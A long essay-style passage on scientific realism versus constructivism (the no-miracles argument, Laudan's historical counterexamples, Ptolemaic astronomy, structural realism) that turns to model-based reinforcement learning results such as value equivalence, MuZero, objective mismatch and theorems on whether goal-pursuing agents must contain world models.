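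Arguing from success to truth is harder than arguing from truth to success, because mistakes can cancel out. A driver who overestimates both the distance and her speed may still arrive on time. Realists therefore usually rely on inference to the best explanation. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* takes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who is not a realist about science. If you hear scratching in the wall and your cheese disappears, you infer that there is a mouse, not merely that everything will go on as if there were one. In 1975 Hilary Putnam applied the same kind of reasoning to science as a whole, writing that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...".

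A theory doesn't have to be true to have small successes. McAllister (1993) observes that false premises that entail true conclusions of limited scope are easy to construct, so a theory's agreement with a few known facts would be a very poor reason to think it close to the truth. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, restated Putnam's argument in terms of probability and found that its strength depends on the scientific field and how stable theories are in that field.

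An example shows why the background matters. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate models are true, that true models always pass a test, and that false ones pass 5% of the time. About 50 false models will pass along with the 10 true ones, so a model that passes has only about a one in six chance of being true. With three independent tests, fewer than one false model should pass them all, and nearly every survivor will be true. But the tests have to be independent. The two pictures of the watch's gears agree about the hands at every moment, so checking the time repeatedly will never distinguish between them.

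### False theories that worked

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1981) answered Putnam by listing past theories that were successful even though, as far as we can now tell, their central terms refer to nothing. His examples included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. He guessed that one could find half a dozen such theories for every successful theory whose terms do refer.

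Some items on Laudan's list are more convincing than others. The humoral theory of medicine was not very good at curing people, but the aether is much harder for realists to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as a vibration in the aether, and it implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Experiment confirmed this surprising prediction. Realists sometimes restrict their argument to mature sciences, which doesn't exclude the aether, because nineteenth-century physics was a mature science. Laudan adds that James Clerk Maxwell considered the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

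Laudan also denied that truth explains success as easily as realists suppose. Few people claim that current theories are exactly true, so realists appeal to approximate truth, but he complained that none of them had clearly explained what that meant. On one proposal, a theory is approximately true if it has many more true consequences than false ones. But such a theory could still be wrong about everything anyone has tested. He also accused realists of begging the question. They treat realism as a hypothesis that the success of science confirms, but their critics doubt that a theory's success is a reason to believe its claims about unobservable things.

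Ptolemaic astronomy shows how a false theory can succeed. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, placed the Earth at rest near the centre of the planets' motions. About every 26 months, Mars appears to stop, move backwards against the stars for about ten weeks and then go forwards again. Ptolemy explained this by having Mars travel round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, the deferent. When Mars is on the inner part of the epicycle, its motion there carries it backwards faster than the deferent carries it forwards.

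Mars does not circle an empty point in space, and the Earth isn't at rest. But if we treat the orbits of both planets as circles round the Sun, we can get from the Earth to Mars by going from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars:

$$\overrightarrow{\text{Earth–Mars}} = \overrightarrow{\text{Sun–Mars}} + \overrightarrow{\text{Earth–Sun}}.$$

The first arrow on the right turns once every 687 days, and the second, which is shorter, turns once a year. Together they trace a large circle with a smaller circle moving along it. Ptolemy's deferent therefore corresponds to Mars's orbit, and his epicycle corresponds to the Earth's. He gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 and the deferent a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The modern value for the ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's is about 0.656.

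Ptolemy's theory got the planets' directions nearly right because it had part of the structure right, even though it was wrong about which bodies were moving. The outer planets all move around their epicycles in step with the Sun. His system leaves this coincidence unexplained, but we would expect it if each epicycle really reflects the Earth's own motion.

Laudan notes that Copernicus did not keep the equant, a point away from the centre of the deferent from which the centre of the epicycle would appear to move at a constant rate. But the equant was closer to the truth than the uniform motion that Copernicus preferred. Kepler later found that planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and seen from the other focus, a planet does move at an almost constant rate. Kepler's theory therefore explained why this discarded part of Ptolemy's theory had worked.

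Other parts of the system were viable only as long as astronomers used them just to predict directions. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon predicts its direction fairly well, but puts it almost twice as close at some times as at others, so the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide. It never does. His arrangement also kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never appear almost full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it does.

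Many realists respond to Laudan with a strategy that *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes as finding the parts of a false theory that produced its success and arguing that those parts were at least approximately true. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) uses the change from Ptolemy to Kepler, and both theories' successful predictions for Mars, as a case study for this kind of realism. Many realists give most weight to predictions of things a theory wasn't built to fit, so an earlier paper, *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* (Carman and Díez, 2015), examined whether Ptolemy made any.

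Stanford (2003) calls such realist victories Pyrrhic. We can pick out the sound parts of Ptolemy's theory because we have Kepler's, but we don't have the successors to today's theories. If Maxwell had tried to name the part of optics least likely to be revised, he might well have chosen the aether. Picking out the sound parts of past theories makes it plausible that successful theories are usually partly true, but it helps much less in identifying which parts are true.

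### Survival of the successful

Van Fraassen thought that the success of scientific theories could be explained without appealing to their truth. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he compared theories to mice. We might say that a mouse runs from a cat because it correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. A Darwinist can say instead that animals which didn't cope with their enemies have died out. Scientists likewise discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones we still have are successful.

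This is close to von Glasersfeld's account of adaptation, but van Fraassen is not a constructivist in von Glasersfeld's sense, although he calls his position constructive empiricism. He holds that theories make literal claims about unobservable things, and that these claims are true or false. But he thinks accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about everything observable.

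The philosophers Peter Lipton and Stathis Psillos replied with the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The club's rule explains why all its members have red hair, but not why any particular member has it, which depends on her genes. Similarly, selection explains why scientists now use successful theories, but not what makes a given theory succeed, or why it should keep succeeding in new experiments after scientists have selected it.

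I'd expect the realist's explanation and van Fraassen's to be compatible, as the club's rule and the genes are.

Van Fraassen also said that the surviving theories are those that latched on to actual regularities in nature, which gives a reason to expect further success. But a theory that has captured a regularity matches the world in at least that respect, which is more than von Glasersfeld would allow. Still, realists can't assume that all successful theories succeed for the same reason, since one may have the hidden mechanism right while another has only captured a pattern in the observations.

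Machine learning involves an especially direct kind of selection, because training repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to reduce its errors. That explains why a trained network does well on its training examples, but not why it does well on new ones. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* discusses AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and argues that if Putnam's argument is sound, a version of it is also sound for such systems. Their success would be evidence that they accurately represent critical aspects of what they model. In a later talk, *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, a proponent of this argument raised two doubts about it and offered a different version. Either way, the conclusion depends on Putnam's argument being sound, so anyone whom Laudan has persuaded to reject that argument for physics has no reason to accept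 the conclusion for AlphaFold2.

### Structural realism

John Worrall proposed a position between Putnam's and Laudan's in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted to take seriously both the success of science and its history of abandoned theories. He suggested that theories are often wrong about what things are but right about how they are related, and that this structure survives when scientists replace one theory with another.

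Worrall's main example was Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which the ray travels, the reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, has the size

$$\frac{\sin(i - r)}{\sin(i + r)},$$

where $i$ is the angle at which the light arrives and $r$ is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. If the light arrives at 45 degrees, ordinary glass reflects about 9% of its energy. Fresnel thought he was describing vibrations in an elastic aether. In Maxwell's later theory light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, and physicists no longer believe in the aether at all, but the same equation follows.

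Laudan had already denied that surviving equations were enough for a realist. Aether theorists also made claims about the aether's density and fine structure, which no later theory without an aether can preserve. He thought a genuine realist must want the earlier theory's objects to survive, and only a "closet positivist" would settle for its mathematics. Worrall in effect settles for the mathematics, but insists that it describes relations in the world and not just patterns in our observations.

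This raises Newman's problem again, which Frigg and Votsis (2011) treat as the most notable objection to the view that we can know only structure. A structural realist who claims merely that some relations in the world satisfy Fresnel's equation says almost nothing about the unobserved world. One proposed fix requires the relations to hold by physical necessity, which would exclude accidents of naming. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this works only with a restriction on which relations count, which its proponents had hoped to avoid. Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative. The causal requirement that helped with the robot would also help here, but a structural realist who adopts it must admit that she knows more than pure structure.

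Constructivists can accept much of Worrall's account, including that Fresnel's equation outlived the aether and that physicists were sensible to keep it. But they can say the equation survived because people keep tools that work. Stemeroff (2022) notes this possibility, quoting Psillos, that the retention of structure might be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". To rule this out, a structural realist has to argue that successive theories keep the same structure because they represent the same reality.

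Karakostas and Hadzidaki (2005), in *Realism vs. Constructivism in Contemporary Physics*, argue against constructivism that the objects of science reflect objective structural features of the physical world and are not personal or social constructions. Yet they give up the older realist idea that physical objects have all their properties independently of measurement. In quantum mechanics, they say, we can't consistently assign definite values to all of an object's measurable quantities without specifying an experimental arrangement. This concession gives constructivists only limited support, because an experimental arrangement is a physical set-up, not a way of thinking.

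Von Glasersfeld would have rejected structural realism as well as stronger kinds of realism. When he denied that knowledge could match reality, he had relations and structure in mind, not pictorial likeness. A more moderate constructivist might accept that models capture structure, provided it is the structure of experience. In the case of the closed watch, she can agree that the two pictures of the gears share something worth keeping, because she can see for herself that the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. A structural realist would add that something inside the case, whatever it is made of, connects the two hands and keeps them in that ratio.

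## Models that are right only for a given purpose

Structural realists and constructivists can agree to keep an equation and still disagree about what it describes. Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied what a model can get wrong without misleading the agent that plans with it, a narrower question that can be answered mathematically. With their concept of value equivalence, we can calculate something very close to viability and work out when a model that serves its purposes has to be true.

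### Value equivalence

Designers usually train a model to predict what happens next, and only afterwards use it for planning. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued that a system with limited capacity does better if it learns a model suited to the planning it will do. When the system plans by calculating values, two models are interchangeable if those calculations give the same results with either.

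The basic calculation looks one step ahead. Suppose an agent in state $s$ follows a policy $\pi$ for one step, and a function $v$ gives a number to each state where it might end up. The value of $s$ is then

$$T_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the policy chooses action $a$, $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for that action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call $T_\pi$ a Bellman operator. If you put a model's rewards and transition probabilities in place of the real ones, you get the model's own version, $\tilde{T}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

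$$\tilde{T}_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Viability was relative to a goal and a range of experience. In this definition, the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ represent the agent's goal, and the policies in $\Pi$ limit what it does and therefore what it encounters.

Value equivalence is stricter than viability in one way, because it requires correct values and not just good choices. The can-collecting robot's false model was viable for its original task. It is value equivalent for the policy of recharging, whose value doesn't depend on the wrong number, but not for the policy of always searching, which the model undervalues.

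### A lift that stops at the wrong floor

A model can have the right values and be wrong about everything that happens. Suppose the robot works in a building with four floors, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $u$, and is now on floor $u$. It can take the lift (action $a$), which stops at $x$ or $y$ with probability 0.5 each, or stay where it is (action $b$). In the robot's model, the lift always stops at $z$. The floors have different values depending on whether the robot wants to collect cans or to charge its battery:

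| Goal | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting cans | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Charging | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If we ignore discounting and any rewards along the way, the lift is really worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 for collecting cans, and staying is worth 4. The false model also gives 5 for the lift, because that is the value of $z$, and 4 for staying. The robot therefore takes the lift, as it would with a true model, although the lift never stops where the false model predicts.

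When the robot needs to charge, the lift is worth 0 and staying is worth 4, so it should stay. The false model assigns the lift a value of 8, so the robot takes it to a floor worth nothing. The error was harmless under the previous goal, but under this one it leads to the worst available choice.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) would call the robot's model a case of "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it is correct about value but wrong about what the system will observe. Von Glasersfeld would probably have found the model inadequate even for collecting cans. It predicts that the robot will arrive at $z$, but the robot arrives somewhere else. This is the kind of failed expectation that made the child with the beetle revise her concept. The model also predicts 5 cans every time, but the robot gets either 10 or none. A model can be value equivalent despite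 any surprise that leaves the expected value unchanged, so in this respect value equivalence is a weaker requirement than viability across the whole of experience.

### How many goals it takes to fix a model

Each further goal can rule out more false models. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, which always includes the true model. With enough policies and functions, only the true model remains.

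For the lift, three suitable goals are enough. Let $d_x$, $d_y$, $d_z$ and $d_u$ be the differences between the model's probability and the true one for each floor. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the differences sum to 0. If the model also gives the lift the right value for three goals with value functions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, then

$$d_x + d_y + d_z + d_u = 0,$$

$$v_i(x)\,d_x + v_i(y)\,d_y + v_i(z)\,d_z + v_i(u)\,d_u = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

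These are four equations in four unknowns. If they are independent, every difference must be zero, so the model's probabilities are the true ones. Independence excludes goals that add no information, such as a goal that makes every floor worth the same, for which all models give the same answer, or a goal that counts each can twice.

A model can give the right values for two goals and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose the lift really stops at each of the four floors with probability 0.25, while a model gives $x$, $y$, $z$ and $u$ probabilities of 0.28, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.05. Under both sets of probabilities, the lift is worth 4.75 for collecting cans and 3 for charging. If the robot then has to deliver a parcel worth 10 to floor $y$, the lift's true value is 2.5, but the model gives 3.2. With the original lift, two goals happen to be enough to determine the probabilities. Its true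 value for charging is 0, so a model that matches this value must give $z$ and $u$ zero probability. Matching the value for collecting cans then requires probabilities of 0.5 each for $x$ and $y$.

The same reasoning applies to the whole building. With four floors and two actions, there are eight probability distributions to learn, each with three free numbers, or 24 in total. Each goal gives one equation per distribution, so three goals give 24 equations. Together, the policies must include both actions on every floor. Two policies are enough if one always takes the lift and the other always stays. Grimm and colleagues count as many functions as there are states, which would be four here, because they don't use the fact that probabilities sum to 1.

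This is a small mathematical case of Whyte's idea that a true belief is one that would work whatever you wanted. It counts against von Glasersfeld's claim that success gives no clue about the world, because a model with the right values for three suitable goals can't be wrong about the lift. Constructivists could also use it to argue that truth is just viability for enough goals and that nobody needs a separate standard.

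Constructivists can object that the proof compares only models that share somebody's list of four floors, so it can't show that dividing the building into those four states was right. That seems correct to me, although, as with the robot's map, choosing the list doesn't determine what is true of the floors on it. A more practical objection is that the proof requires exact values, but a robot can only estimate them from a limited number of lift rides.

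### One goal pursued in every possible way

Having many policies is no substitute for having many goals. The collapse to a single model depends on functions that may have nothing to do with the agent's actual rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, kept the rewards fixed and required only that each policy have the same long-run value in the model as in the environment:

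$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Under this definition, many false models can remain even if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. In a simulated building called Four Rooms, one such model often moved the agent diagonally, which the environment doesn't allow. These errors have to balance out, because every policy still has exactly its true value in the model.

They also proved that the best policy in any of these models is the best policy in the environment. The model only has to be right about the value of every deterministic policy, meaning one that always chooses the same action in the same state. An agent with one fixed goal can therefore act perfectly on a false model, which strongly supports the constructivist view. The model's errors can be large, since it may give arbitrary behaviour to any feature of the environment that never affects value, such as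 the background of an image.

How much a goal reveals also depends on the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the only reward is for reaching the exit. A position's value then depends only on its distance from the exit, so two positions equally far away have the same value and can't be told apart by it. But if the environment is finite and every action has one fixed result, almost any other choice of rewards gives each position its own value, and a single goal is enough to identify the result of every action.

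An environment is harder to identify when actions have random results. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four up, there are environments that no single goal can identify, even if you know the value of every policy at every discount factor. If an action can lead to at most $N$ known states, $N - 1$ goals are enough for almost any choice of rewards, which matches the three needed for the lift. If nobody knows which states those are, $2N - 1$ goals are enough. In their experiments with three versions of Four Rooms, one goal was enough to recover the environment almost perfectly when moves had fixed results. A windy version took four goals, and a version with random teleporting took 20.

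Constructivists can cite a proof that a false model can support perfect action for one goal, while realists can cite a proof that it cannot do so across a modest number of varied goals. Neither proof establishes how many goals a real system has. Related theorems address how to recover a model from an agent's actions without access to its values.

### MuZero

MuZero, a system that DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a model that nobody asked to resemble its environment. Its predecessor AlphaZero used the exact rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) to look ahead. MuZero had to learn a model instead, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three parts:

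- A representation function turns past observations, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers inside the network.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward and a new hidden state.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value, which in chess amount to the promising moves and the likely winner.

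MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible futures made entirely of hidden states. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

During training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and feeds the recorded actions into the model for five steps. At each step it compares three predictions with targets from the recording. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

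$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat{r}_k) + \ell^v(v_{t+k}, \hat{v}_k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat{\pi}_k)\Big],$$

where hats mark the model's predictions and each $\ell$ measures an error. The target $r$ is the reward that MuZero received. The target $v$ is the final result of a board game or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The target $\pi$ is the policy that the search recommended at that point.

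This formula does not compare a hidden state with the board or require the network to reconstruct the screen image. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". That description closely fits von Glasersfeld's view that knowledge is built for use.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which used no model.

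But MuZero's success doesn't show that its model is false. In the lift example, $z$ was the name of a particular floor, so a model that sent the lift to $z$ was plainly wrong. MuZero's hidden states have no such names, so if the dynamics function produced a hidden state worth 5 after a lift ride, a realist could read it as an accurate summary of "$x$ or $y$, with equal chances". Training doesn't require the model to match the environment, but a match might still develop because it helps with prediction. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence of a mismatch, citing an earlier study which found that the dynamics function can diverge significantly from real transitions.

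### MuZero away from its usual play

MuZero's training also doesn't ensure that the model's values are right for unfamiliar policies. According to *Proper Value Equivalence*, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's training formula limits the model's value error only for the policy the system is currently following. The guarantee of perfect planning requires the values to be right for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to be right about those as well, which raised MuZero's median score across the 57 Atari games.

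He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the game actually gave.

For an agent's own policy, the model's predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences but became worse over longer ones. The longest sequences tested were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the policies that the same agents followed later. An agent can't discover a better policy by searching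 a model that is wrong about that policy.

In normal play, MuZero's policy network steers the search towards moves it already favours. To make the search depend on the model alone, He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. The search then worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far worse than the same search with the game's true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance from the policy network, searching the learned model improved on the network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout it brought no improvement.

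They concluded that the policy network makes the search more efficient and keeps it in the region where the model is accurate. The model resembles the bricklayer's belief about arches, and the policy network that MuZero's designers included is, in effect, the equivalent of the bricklayer's habit of using bricks.

The results don't show that a model trained to predict observations would have done better, though He and colleagues suspected that it might when data is scarce and left the comparison to future research. A value-based model isn't always so limited. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. MuZero's policy and value networks helped guide that search, though, so the experiment tested the whole system rather than the model alone.

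### Better predictions and worse decisions

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether more accurate models produce better decisions, as you might expect if accuracy were the right goal. They used 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 models of Half Cheetah, a simulated running animal. They scored each model by its likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to what happened, and measured the reward that a planner earned with it.

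Likelihood and reward rose together when the test data came from expert performances. The relationship weakened as the data covered more of the possible situations, and there was no clear trend when the data covered all of them. During training on Cart Pole, reward and predictive accuracy also peaked at very different times. Lambert and colleagues called this problem objective mismatch, because training optimizes the model's predictions, while the planner uses the model to choose actions that earn high reward.

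They then looked for an extreme case. They took a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted the last layer of its network, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner perform badly without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in their predictions changed the outcome.

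A realist can explain why a model with a higher likelihood may serve its purpose less well, without giving up accuracy as the goal. Likelihood averages over all situations, so it can improve while the model gets worse in the one that matters. This couldn't happen with a perfect model, but every learned model is imperfect. Designers therefore have to decide which errors to accept, and the average is a poor guide to that decision.

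Limited capacity makes the choice unavoidable. I'll adapt an example from a proof by Grimm and colleagues. A robot tries to leave a landing. It stays put with probability 0.2, reaches the kitchen with probability 0.7 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.1. Its model can store only the chance of staying put, and has to divide the rest equally between the kitchen and the stairs:

| | Stays put | Kitchen | Stairs |
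|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Highest likelihood | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right about falls | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model with the highest likelihood gives a fall four times its true probability. The model that is right about falls is badly wrong about everything else, but if only falls matter, it is the better model. Grimm and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on three small tasks. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models' capacity was most restricted.

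When a system can be accurate about only some things, a less accurate model can be more useful than a more accurate one. This supports constructivists against the usual realist view that a more accurate model is always at least as useful. Realists are still right that the useful model has to be accurate about something, in this case the stairs.

Narrowing a model to its task also has drawbacks. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to situations close to an expert's path. This improved performance when data was limited, but reduced it when all the data came from too near the path, because the planner lacked the information to act well when it strayed. The method also requires knowing the best path beforehand.

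Later work treats the mismatch as a general problem. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of proposed solutions, reports that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the resulting actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the mismatch is often tolerable for a single task but critical to fix when the environment changes. The lift example is similar, except that the goal changed and the building stayed the same.

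### Planning with values alone in 2026

In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) built a planner for simulated robots that have to reach a requested goal after learning only from recordings. If a recording shows a robot getting from one state to another in 12 steps, we can treat the later state as a goal and calculate the earlier state's value from the number of steps. Hu and Xu trained their world model only to get these values right and did not require it to predict the next state.

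On 17 sets of recordings that gave the robots' states directly, VPFlow reached the goal 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best of five methods that use no world model. On 13 sets that gave only images, it succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the best of those methods. Three planners whose models do predict future states scored zero on 12 of the 13 image sets.

Hu and Xu also retrained their own model to predict its next internal state, leaving everything else the same. Its prediction errors became between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but its success rate didn't improve on any of the four sets they tried. The rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0% in a task with several household-like objects, and from 79.2% to zero in one where a robot arm moves a cube.

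The cube task isn't strong evidence that accuracy is harmful, because the model's nearly perfect prediction score didn't mean that it was accurate about its environment. The model had to predict states that its own encoder produced, and the encoder could change during training. If an encoder turns every image into nearly the same set of numbers, the next set is easy to predict but contains no information about the cube. Hu and Xu identify this failure, called representation collapse, and note that their design had none of the usual safeguards against it.

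The failure of the three rival planners is also hard to interpret, because they differ from VPFlow in both what they predict and how they search. They search directly over actions and can drift towards actions unlike any in the recordings. When Hu and Xu made their own planner search this way without changing its world model, its average success across all 30 sets fell from 52.1% to 10.0%.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that a state built for prediction and a state built for control need different tests. VPFlow supports this, since relying on prediction error would have led its designers to choose the worse planner. But VPFlow's large prediction errors aren't necessarily failures to match the environment, because they measure the distance between two of its own internal states, one that it imagined and one that its encoder produced from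 the real scene.

The values VPFlow had to get right depended on the environment. The number of steps a robot took between two places depends on the walls and objects around it, as well as on its route. VPFlow also learned these distances for many different goals. Your distances from several landmarks can fix your position on a map, though one distance alone is little help. A model trained only on values may therefore contain more of the environment's structure than its designers asked for.

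## Whether pursuing many goals forces an accurate model

If training a model on many goals can teach it more of its environment's structure than its designers asked for, perhaps any system that succeeds at enough goals must have an accurate model. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim. If it held for every successful system, a system's knowledge could never work without being true, and little of the constructivist position would remain.

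### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that pursuing goals requires a model comes from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to change the making of models "from optional to compulsory". They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. Their theorem is much weaker than the paper's title, which people often quote as if it were the theorem.

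A regulator responds to disturbances in a way that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby count it as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of outcome $z$. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state of the system, and these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. A regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several responses produce that outcome, it needs only one of them. So the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of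 the system.

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that, in the simplest optimal regulator, a mapping connects the system's states to the regulator's responses. They call such a regulator a model, but the mapping may send every state to the same response. Suppose a device controls the blinds in a photographer's darkroom and has to keep the light level constant in all weathers. It can leave the blinds shut. The room is then always dark, the entropy of the light level is zero, and no regulator could do better. By Conant and Ashby's definition the device is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

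The good regulator theorem also uses "good" in a weak sense. The blog post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* describes a thermostat that reliably keeps a room far too hot for a home. It still counts as good because the temperature hardly varies.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a device that merely copied the state would count as a model without inferring anything. He looked for conditions under which a regulator must build a model. In his version, the regulator first receives evidence about the system and stores the smallest summary it can. It later receives one of several possible tasks and must act as well as that summary allows.

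Suppose a robot looks round an office each morning, and what it sees makes the chance of finding cans in the kitchen 0.2, 0.6 or 0.7. If its only afternoon task makes a trip to the kitchen worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.5, it only needs to store "go" or "don't go". If another possible task makes the trip worthwhile only above 0.65, it must also distinguish 0.6 from 0.7. Once the possible tasks are varied enough, every difference in the probabilities affects some decision. Wentworth proved that the smallest adequate summary is then equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the evidence supports.

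His result depends on memory being scarce. A robot with enough memory could store its morning photographs and calculate the probabilities only when it needed them. But the useful idea turned out to be that a variety of possible tasks forces a system to keep information it might otherwise discard.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a version of the theorem that does cover every good regulator, but its conclusion is weaker. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment and updating them consistently. The observer chooses the interpretation, and others may fit equally well, but the patterns in the agent's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real.

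This theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Constructivists may like that the model depends partly on who describes the system. But because the theorem covers doorstops, it can't show that a successful agent must have learned anything.

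### Reading probabilities from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the transition probabilities themselves. It responds to a long debate about whether capable agents need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they don't, because the world is its own best model.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and chooses its actions based on its current goal and what has happened so far, never at random.

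The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues join these into sequences, such as a robot cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. They also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

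They measure performance by a failure rate, $\delta$, which is a form of regret. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

Given all this, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, and the error is limited:

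$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the lift example, three goals were enough to determine the probabilities, but only for someone who could see the values the model assigned. Here, seeing the agent's choices is enough.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. For example, the can-collecting robot's battery has a 0.5 chance of surviving a search when it is low. We give the robot a goal that it can reach in either of two ways, both involving ten searches on a low battery. In one, the battery survives at most $k$ of the searches, and in the other it survives more than $k$. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first action, say by searching if it is aiming for "at most $k$" and waiting if it is aiming for "more than $k$". After that, it can affect the result only by going back and searching until it has made all ten attempts.

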